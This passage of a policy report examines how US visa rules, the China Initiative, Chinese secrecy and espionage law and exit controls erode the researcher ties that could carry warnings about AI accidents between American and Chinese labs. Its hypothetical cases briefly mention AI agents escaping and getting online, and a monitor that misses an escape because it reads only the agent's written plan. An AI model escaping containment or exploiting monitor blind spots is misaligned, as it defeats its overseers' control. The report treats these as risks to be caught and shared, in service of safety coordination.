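It is also much easier to think about leaving than to leave. The same study used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to trace scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China. By 2018, when the China Initiative started, the number of junior scientists returning each year was already four to five times the average for 2005 to 2010. By 2021 it was five to six times that average, except in the life sciences. The increase sped up, but most of it happened before the programme could have caused it. Far fewer scientists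 left than stayed, and the same was true of the 100 AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed.

Better jobs in China explain at least part of the change. Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished, that five or ten years earlier, people who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but by 2025 China had plenty of such jobs. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the same point. Chinese AI and chip companies have also been giving engineers shares to keep them, according to Stan. Worries about American visas can add to the effect by making a good offer from Beijing more attractive.

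A researcher's move from the United States to China can make it easier to pass warnings between the two countries. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a well-known computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article thanking Donald Trump for sending him home circulated widely on Chinese social media. Whatever his reasons for returning, he had known American computer scientists for years, and they could now call a former colleague in Beijing.

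### Dropping collaborators

Scientists who stay may decide that working with people in China is no longer worth the trouble. In the survey, 65% worried about their collaborations with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form, and two-thirds feared that their Chinese collaborators would bring suspicion on them.

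In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, usually without a criminal case.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared two groups of senior life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. Because both groups had worked with foreigners, a general decline in international science should have affected both.

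The method compares how much each group changed, and the averages for all publications show how it works.

| | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations a year, co-authors in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | 38.4% |
| Citations a year, co-authors only elsewhere | 114.0 | 47.9 | 42.0% |

Citations fell steeply for both scientists with Chinese co-authors and the comparison group, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. But scientists with Chinese co-authors kept about 9% less of their earlier total than the comparison group did. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimated the gap at about 10%. The number of papers barely changed.

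The gap began to open in 2019, before China closed its borders during the pandemic, so the pandemic doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The gap appeared at most universities, including those with no publicly known investigation. Citations may have fallen because the work got worse or because other scientists avoided citing it, and the study provides no way to tell which.

Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the numbers. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Such work was still legal, but any mistake in reporting might bring intense scrutiny, and they had to keep asking university administrators what the current rules allowed. Several changed their research topics. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt the pressure more strongly. The NIH's director later acknowledged that Asian colleagues "may feel targeted and alienated", according to *Pandora's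 Box*.

In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other sciences, including computing. They matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year and moved further from their usual topics. (Gang Chen himself switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.) Changing topic helped some scientists recover their funding, but it did not clearly protect those of Asian descent or those early in their careers.

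By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering, computing and physics. Li and colleagues treat this as people leaving research, but some of the computing scientists may have joined companies that publish little, which could put them closer to an AI accident than before.

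Better jobs in China are a weaker explanation here. They do not explain why an American agency would give less money to a professor working in the United States, and Jia and colleagues found that too few scientists had moved abroad to affect their result.

Neither study looks at AI separately, and the evidence in AI points less clearly to the China Initiative. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. It estimated how many papers each pair of countries would write together if researchers chose partners at random, given how much each country collaborates overall. Since the 2000s, American and Chinese researchers have written fewer joint papers than this estimate, and the gap has grown even though the number of joint papers has risen.

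The gap opened too early to have been caused by a programme that began in 2018. The cause may not even be mainly political. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart from one another, including the largest in the European Union, which have no comparable dispute.

Joint work on AI safety has also been fairly resilient. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers and still held that position when they wrote in 2025. The China Initiative began and ended between those years. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign authors.

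When two researchers lose a joint project, they lose a reason to talk every week, though the loss does not end their friendship. They also lose an innocent explanation for asking each other technical questions. For example, two people writing a paper about monitoring can discuss blind spots in monitors without surprising anyone.

### Visa rules since 2020

The tester in the invented example knows her friend because they shared an office as doctoral students. Some visa rules prevent such friendships from forming, while others make it harder for existing friends to meet.

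*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) bars some Chinese citizens from entering on the F and J visas that students and visiting researchers use. It applies to anyone above undergraduate level who has studied at, worked for or received money from a Chinese body that supports "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. The proclamation does not name these bodies, so the State Department decides which ones count. Someone whose only link is a first degree from such a university can therefore be refused a visa. Permanent residents are exempt, as are people in fields that would not help the Chinese military, but AI is unlikely to qualify as such a field.

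The State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation by autumn 2020, and the Biden administration kept enforcing it, according to the legal website Law and Border. Its main effect on friendships takes years to appear, because a student it kept out in 2020 might otherwise have finished a doctorate in 2025 or 2026 and would only now be starting a job at an AI lab.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". About 280,000 Chinese students were in the country, according to GBH's *Rubio says U.S. will aggressively revoke visas for many Chinese students* (2025). The next day his spokeswoman declined to give examples of critical fields (Ambrose 2025, American Institute of Physics), but a student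 working on AI could reasonably assume that AI was one.

The Trump administration began revoking the visas of some students with ties to the Chinese government, but Trump also said that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion piece, urged him to reverse that decision. The number of new visas fell. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) cites a report by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, that counted 40,034 visas for China, 34% fewer than in 2024. The report covered May to August 2025, according to People's Daily's *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026). A pause of about three weeks in student visa interviews that summer may explain part of the fall, and some students may not have applied.

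In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. It applied to workers outside the country, and the government later confirmed that most students already in the United States could switch to an H-1B without their employer paying. But a student who left before officials had approved the switch could trigger the fee, which gave students another reason not to travel to Beijing. In 2026 the administration proposed a fee of $103,265, according to Stan. The leading AI labs can easily afford that. Universities and small start-ups often can't, so the fee may push Chinese researchers who come to the United States towards the largest companies, which have the strictest secrecy rules.

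Since 1978 foreign students have been able to stay for as long as their studies lasted. In the most recent change, announced in July 2026, the administration set a limit of four years, which it said would combat visa fraud and protect national security, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*. Many doctorates take five or six years. Yang Zhilin finished his in four, which would have just met the limit. Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, reports that the change made Chinese students already in the country more anxious.

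Some politicians want to go much further. That same month, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked Rubio to suspend and cancel every F-1 and J-1 student visa held by a Chinese citizen, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas* (2026).

| Measure | Whom it affects | Contact it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Graduate students and researchers with links to certain Chinese institutions | Years in the same American department |
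| Rubio's announcement (2025) | Chinese students already in America, and new applicants | Visits to China, since a student may not get back in |
| H-1B fee (2025) | Companies hiring people from abroad | Working together at an American company |
| Four-year limit (2026) | Foreign students | Long doctorates, and the friendships they produce |

### Conferences and trips home

Many Chinese researchers in the United States are now wary of going abroad because they fear that officials won't let them back in, according to Metz and Tan. In December 2025 Business Insider reported that Google had advised employees on visas against international travel because American embassies were taking so long to process renewals. The company was trying to protect its staff from getting stuck abroad, but such advice also keeps people from seeing friends and old classmates on visits or at conferences.

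Flying between the two countries is also harder. At the end of 2025, there were still fewer than 30% as many daily flights as before the pandemic, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

Conferences partly make up for this. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025, and ByteDance was among its leading sponsors. Recruiters at ByteDance's booth spoke English and Chinese. An engineer from a Chinese company and an old friend from an American one could have had dinner there without either making a special trip.

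Researchers from China can attend a conference in California only if they can get an American visa. The organisers of one such conference ran a second site in Mexico City, partly because visa problems had kept people away from earlier meetings. This helps researchers in Beijing present their papers, but it does less to maintain their friendships with researchers in the United States. A researcher who had been refused an American visa could go to Mexico City, while a Chinese friend at a lab in San Francisco might stay in California for fear of not being let back into the country.

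Device searches at American airports also make contact harder. Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had confiscated and searched their electronic devices, or those of friends and colleagues. Anyone who expects a search may delete years of messages before a flight, or avoid writing anything that would be awkward to explain to an officer, such as a question about a rival lab's log server.

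### Company rules and Yao Shunyu's resignation

AI companies have their own reasons to discourage contact. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other American technology companies were vetting staff and job applicants more closely because of the threat of Chinese espionage. OpenAI later required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms. Such measures limit who hears of an accident, and employees learn from them that the company is interested in whom they know.

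An employer can discourage foreign contacts just by asking employees to report them. An engineer who must list and explain six friends at Chinese companies may expect to lose the more interesting project to a colleague who has none to list. Letting a few friendships lapse is an easy way to shorten the list. None of the leading labs has published figures on how often this happens.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in China or other countries where it does not sell its models. It had already excluded customers in China, and the new rule extended the ban to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic said Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude to help train competing models.

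The rule closes an ordinary business route for warnings, in which a supplier can tell its customers when a safeguard fails and customers can report faults. A Chinese company that uses Claude through an unauthorised account can hardly report a fault to Anthropic, so its engineers would have to keep quiet or ask someone they know. The rule doesn't stop an Anthropic employee from writing to a friend at a Chinese company.

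Public statements can matter as much as rules. Yao Shunyu, the researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google, wrote that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's "anti-China statements". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with them too, but wrote, "I don't think there is a way for me to stay". He said the statements accounted for about 40% of his reason for leaving, and that he could not discuss the rest because it involved internal matters.

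His case is a poor example of people leaving the country, because he went to another American company. Whatever ties he has in China moved with him from Anthropic to Google. If other researchers made the same choice, a lab that was outspoken about the Chinese threat could end up with few employees whom anyone in Beijing would believe if the lab had to give a warning. A single resignation is far from proof that this is happening, and Anthropic might reply that it would accept the loss to keep its models secure.

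### Falling silent with friends

None of the studies asked whether people had stopped telling friends about dangers, so the effect on warnings has to be inferred. The closest evidence comes from the reasons academics gave Xie and colleagues for feeling unsafe. Two-thirds cited American investigations of Chinese-origin researchers. 37% thought either government might target their family, friends or collaborators over something they said or did, and 31% feared that others might report them to one of the governments. People with such fears would presumably hesitate to send a sensitive message.

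Employees of AI labs could be either more frightened or less frightened than these academics. They don't risk making mistakes on grant forms, and many earn enough to hire a good lawyer. But professors mostly discuss work they intend to publish, whereas a tester knows things her employer wants to keep secret. She also has no tenure, and if she is on a visa, losing her job could mean leaving the country within a couple of months.

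People on temporary visas may now have more to fear than well-known professors do. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a strong critic of these investigations, reports that the journal Science found the FBI had shifted its attention from senior academics to graduate students and junior researchers on visas. A professor such as Chen can fight a charge in court and win, but the government can end a student's stay without proving a crime to a jury.

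Private conversations may also survive better than the studies suggest. Joint papers and second jobs leave public records, which investigators used to find people, so a cautious scientist would give those up first. Two friends could stop writing papers together and still message each other every week. A researcher with an attractive job offer from Beijing also has a reason to talk to friends there more often, so such offers can increase contact even as they draw people away from the United States.

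Moderate fear would weaken the channel without closing it. In the earlier calculation, 50 independent ties gave an 80% chance that at least one warning would work. If fear made each person half as likely to speak, that chance would drop to about 54%.

Fear could also make the warnings that are still sent less effective, because it discourages routine contact between friends. As long as the tester writes to her friend every few weeks, a question about log servers is unremarkable. If she had avoided him for two years, he and anyone else who saw the message would wonder why she was suddenly asking.

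## How Chinese secrecy law and travel controls affect contact

A researcher in Beijing has to consider Chinese law before answering a question about his log server. If he tells a friend in California about an accident at his company, he breaks his employer's confidence and may commit a crime. He may also need official permission to travel anywhere they could discuss it in person.

### State secrets, work secrets and espionage

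The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that officials have identified through a legal procedure and that only certain people may know for a set time. The law lists science and technology among the fields it covers and requires every company and citizen to protect state secrets. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the definition is unchanged from the 2010 version. Most accidents inside a private lab would not be state secrets, because nobody would have classified them, but an accident with an AI agent that the lab was building for the armed forces might be.

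The 2024 revision added a looser category called work secrets. Government agencies and related bodies must protect information they produce or obtain in their work if a leak could do harm, even when it is not a state secret. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes in *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* that the term has no clear definition.

Some foreign companies feared that the category would apply to them. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* calls this a misunderstanding. The term had been in China's civil-service law since 2005, and it resembles the "controlled unclassified information" that American agencies protect. The piece acknowledges that the law's new article is ambiguous and that detailed rules were still to come. Its reassurance seems right for a private company such as Moonshot, but less reliable for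 staff at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which might count as one of the related bodies.

Counter-espionage law is a bigger worry for someone at a private lab. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or any other data "related to national security or interests" to a person overseas, even one who doesn't work for an intelligence service. It also covers a Chinese citizen who acts "in collusion" with such a person. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this gives the wider class of information the same protection as state secrets. The law doesn't define which data relate to national interests.

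If a case may be criminal, the Chinese government's secrecy department decides whether the information was a state secret or intelligence, so an engineer might not learn its status until after she has sent it. An American engineer faces some of the same uncertainty about trade secrets, but in the United States a jury decides. The jury at Linwei Ding's trial rejected most of the trade secrets that prosecutors had listed.

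China's Criminal Law normally sets five to ten years in prison for illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to anyone overseas, with lighter penalties for minor cases and up to life in prison or death for the most serious. Since 2021 it has also been a crime to illegally give a company's trade secrets to anyone overseas, normally punishable by up to five years in prison. This second offence better fits an engineer who says too much to a contact overseas.

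### The tester in Beijing

Suppose the tester works at a private lab in Beijing and her old office-mate works at an American one. All four of her possible messages would break an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The table lists the further risks. These are inferences from the laws, since no Chinese court is known to have ruled on a message like hers.

| Message | Main risk beyond her contract | What would make it worse |
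|---|---|---|
| An agent got out on Tuesday, and the lab stopped it within an hour | Small, unless officials see a security matter | The agent reached a ministry or a power company |
| The new model found a flaw and got online in 6 runs out of 40 | Trade secrets | Officials regard the model's hacking ability as a national asset |
| The monitor missed the escape because it reads only the agent's written plan | Trade secrets | State bodies rely on the same monitor |
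| The instructions, tools and code | Trade secrets, export rules and possibly espionage | The code works against software that Chinese agencies use |

American law treats the first message most leniently because a rival can't make money from it. That gives the researcher less protection in Beijing, where information can be sensitive even if it is worthless to a competitor. Li Wenliang's message about the pneumonia in Wuhan had no commercial value, but the police made him sign a statement that it was false.

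China's 2021 rules on software flaws also apply to the fourth message. They forbid people who find a flaw from giving unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's supplier. She could tell the company that makes the log-server software, much as American export rules allow, but she could not tell her friend.

A researcher in China could get into serious trouble over a message without going to court. State security staff on a counter-espionage assignment may inspect electronic devices if a senior officer approves. They may question someone for up to eight hours, or up to 24 in a complicated case, and a person with relevant information may not refuse to provide it. Anyone who discovers espionage must report it, so a nervous colleague who saw the researcher's message might feel obliged to report it.

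These restrictions don't stop an engineer's company from speaking. The team behind the ROME agent published its accident, and there is no sign that anyone punished them for it. Once a lab has published an account, its engineers can discuss those facts much more safely. The risk falls on an employee who discloses an incident alone before the lab has published anything about it.

### Travel controls since 2025

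China has published some of its travel controls. Others are known only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date | Control | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Wall Street Journal report |
| Early 2026 | Prior approval for selected staff at private AI companies | Unnamed sources, reported by Bloomberg on 26 May |
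| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for people who break technology-export rules | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Prior approval for some spouses and children | Unnamed sources, reported by Bloomberg on 28 September |

The 2025 advice stopped short of a ban. Some private-sector engineers already had to tell the authorities about foreign trips, but not necessarily wait for approval. Bloomberg reported that in 2026 certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, learned that they needed approval before going abroad (the full report appears in ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. State companies have long controlled their senior staff's travel this way, but such controls were unusual at private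 firms.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, citing Bloomberg, that top researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. But the Bloomberg text in ThePrint mentions this practice only at state-owned companies and among Communist Party officials, so the claim about private AI staff is doubtful.

The approvals themselves are more credible, though far from certain. Reuters could not immediately verify them (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026), and neither the industry ministry nor the two companies answered Bloomberg's questions. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a milder version of the same policy, which makes Bloomberg's account easier to believe. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list.

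Premier Li Qiang then signed the exit and entry rules on 22 July, the government published them on 31 July, and they took effect on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the relevant articles into English. An exit ban is an order by the Chinese authorities that forbids a person to leave the country.

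Article 4 lets officials ban a citizen from leaving China if the citizen has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on the ban. Under a separate clause, people who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but Article 6 lets them stay silent if an explanation might affect national security. A researcher could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport.

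The rules are narrower than some headlines suggested. They create no general duty to ask permission before leaving, and officials may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer, according to Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analysed the rules for companies. The regulation therefore doesn't seem to be the legal basis for the approvals that Bloomberg described. An older power under the counter-espionage law fits better, because it lets the state security ministry stop a citizen from leaving for a set period if they "may" harm national security once abroad, even if they have done nothing wrong.

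How officials will use the new ban is still unclear. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn this only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). By 6 November, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no detailed rules and no reports of anyone being banned on technology grounds.

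Two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, stresses Bloomberg's caveats that the controls were not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's relatives. Article 4 of the published regulation applies to people who have broken a rule themselves and doesn't mention relatives.

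The travel controls on family members could make a researcher more cautious even if he never travels. If his daughter hopes to study in Singapore, officials could stop her from going because he sent an American a message that looked suspicious.

### Manus and Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials describe the regulation mainly as protection. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists its aims as safeguarding travellers' rights and China's sovereignty, security and development interests. In China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), a professor at the national police university says that people crossed China's borders a record 697 million-plus times in 2025 and that the rules will make their journeys safer. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, promised that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear,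 according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

China's controls on AI staff have more to do with Manus, a company that started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Many in China saw the sale as a loss of technology and people. In April 2026 the Chinese government blocked the deal and made Meta unwind it. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had also barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during their investigation.

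Li Qiang signed new rules on outbound investment on 5 May, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026), and they took effect on 1 July. The rules require permission to export restricted technology and forbid companies to transfer it indirectly by posting technical staff abroad or arranging training, according to investingLive's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology and data transfers* (2026).

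Bloomberg's sources said the travel approvals were not necessarily linked to Manus, and the 2025 advice came before the deal, so the affair can't explain the whole policy. Beijing is also responding to American restrictions. The United States limits the chips that China can buy and bans some Chinese students, while American companies hire many of China's best graduates. In response, China has limited American investment in sensitive technology firms, and the new regulation allows it to refuse entry to foreigners on its sanctions lists. When the government revised the secrecy law in 2024, the head of the secrecy bureau said that "technological self-reliance and strength are the foundation of national prosperity and security," a view that many people in Washington hold about the United States.

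Chinese officials also worry about data leaving through American products. InternetUA reports that in September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Claude, after Anthropic said it had received more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July. The inquiry would give a manager at either company another reason to avoid an unexplained conversation with someone at Anthropic.

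The policy may damage existing ties and prevent new ones. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a return to China now has to ask whether she could leave again. If she stays in California, a Chinese lab misses out on a researcher with American friends.

### The two systems compared

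| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed in advance | Visas for foreigners, and licences for some exports | Approval of some AI staff's travel, and licences for some exports |
| Punishment afterwards | Prosecution, lawsuits, dismissal, loss of a visa | Prosecution, dismissal, exit bans |
| Whom the travel rules cover | Foreigners, especially Chinese students and researchers | Selected AI staff and some relatives, on an unpublished list |
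| Meetings they prevent | Visits to America, and trips home by people who fear they can't return | Trips abroad by leading Chinese researchers |

The American government relies more on punishing violations after they happen. A U.S. citizen who works at OpenAI can fly to Beijing without the government's permission, though her employer may object, and prosecutors get involved only if they suspect she broke the law. China also checks leading AI staff before they travel, so an official can prevent a meeting without knowing what either person planned to say or having to prove anything later.

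American visa rules restrict students and junior staff most, while Chinese travel approval is aimed at founders and senior researchers. Together they affect both the junior testers who see an accident first and the senior people who could stop a release.

Chinese controls probably block warnings from China to America more than warnings going the other way. A sender in Beijing risks an espionage charge as well as her job, and she has no clear way to find out beforehand whether officials consider her information a matter of national security. Americans can partly make up for missing warnings by testing the many Chinese models whose weights are public, but they can't see accidents inside a Chinese lab or problems in a model before its release.

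The first obstacles to sending a warning to China are the sender's contract and American trade-secret law. A friend in Beijing who receives the warning takes much less risk by reading it than by replying, and he can check his own log server without telling anyone. But people often need to ask questions before they understand a warning, as Robert Redfield did when he pressed George Gao about how China was counting cases. Chinese law makes it dangerous to answer such questions.

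Americans could visit Beijing instead, though some will hesitate. Chong pointed to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The American government called the detention improper, and China said he was suspected of breaking its law. Min Zin isn't an AI researcher, but his case could worry researchers who know a lab's secrets.

China does not recognise dual nationality, so researchers who were born there and became American citizens must enter as foreigners. Song and Guan warn that officials are getting better at spotting people who never cancelled their Chinese household registration or who still use Chinese documents. Under the new rules, officials who check an application to enter or leave can also demand electronic data. These checks may deter a professor who only wants to visit a former student.

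### Messages in place of meetings

Researchers who can't meet can still write to each other. WeChat is the easiest way, but it has no end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can read messages and give them to the authorities. China blocks Signal, a more private app, though some people use software to get around the block. The counter-espionage law also allows state security officers to use "technical investigative measures" after strict approval procedures. Most messages between researchers will never interest an officer, but a cautious researcher has to write as if an officer might read them later.

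Some warnings would still get through. The tester in Beijing could send her friend a link to the ROME paper or ask about his log server, and a stranger would see only ordinary technical talk. But she could not safely say that something that happened on Tuesday had prompted her message, so he might put off acting on it for a month.

An employee of a Chinese lab and an employee of an American lab could agree in advance that a link to a certain paper means "we have just had this problem ourselves." This would solve the urgency problem but create a much worse one, because neither of them could easily explain the code if an investigator discovered it.

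Conversation leaves less of a record, but the law can still apply to it. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether oral communication or remote access could count as transferring controlled technology across a border. Explaining the tools over dinner in Singapore might therefore break the same export rules as emailing them.

Meetings build the trust that makes a short message believable, though they were never a good way to send urgent news. Old friends can rely on that trust for some years. Younger researchers who never meet won't have it, so the travel controls may do more harm in 2035 than they do now.

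### Researchers who travel with permission

Beijing still wants Chinese experts at some international meetings, so it approves travel for a few leading researchers. They may not be able to speak frankly, because officials know who is attending and why. Song and Guan recommend that companies check core technical staff before foreign trips, keep written records and set clear limits on what they may share. A delegate who followed those limits could discuss why monitors fail in general but not how his own lab's monitor recently failed.

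The delegate also has to consider what could happen when he returns home. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) notes that, under the new regulation, a provincial government can judge conduct abroad based on what an embassy has verified. The clause covers illegal acts that endanger national security, and a candid remark about a test shouldn't qualify. But the delegate can't be sure that everyone at the embassy would agree, and a ban could keep him from meetings for three years.

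Two past cases give some reason for optimism. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash answered to their government and still changed their minds after private talks, and Gao was frank with Redfield on the telephone. But the Soviet scientists were mostly discussing theories about missile defence. Describing an accident at one's own company is harder, especially with another Chinese delegate at the next table.

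Listening is much easier for a delegate. An American could tell him about a blind spot in a monitor, and he could report it at home to people who already trust him and have the authority to act. He could easily explain how he heard it, because the authorities sent him to the meeting.

A Chinese lab could decide before the trip which facts about an accident its delegate may share, and ask the ministry for permission where the law requires it. The espionage and trade-secret offences both concern information provided illegally, so permission would remove much of his legal risk. He could then describe the blind spot and answer questions about it, though he would be speaking for his lab rather than as a friend.
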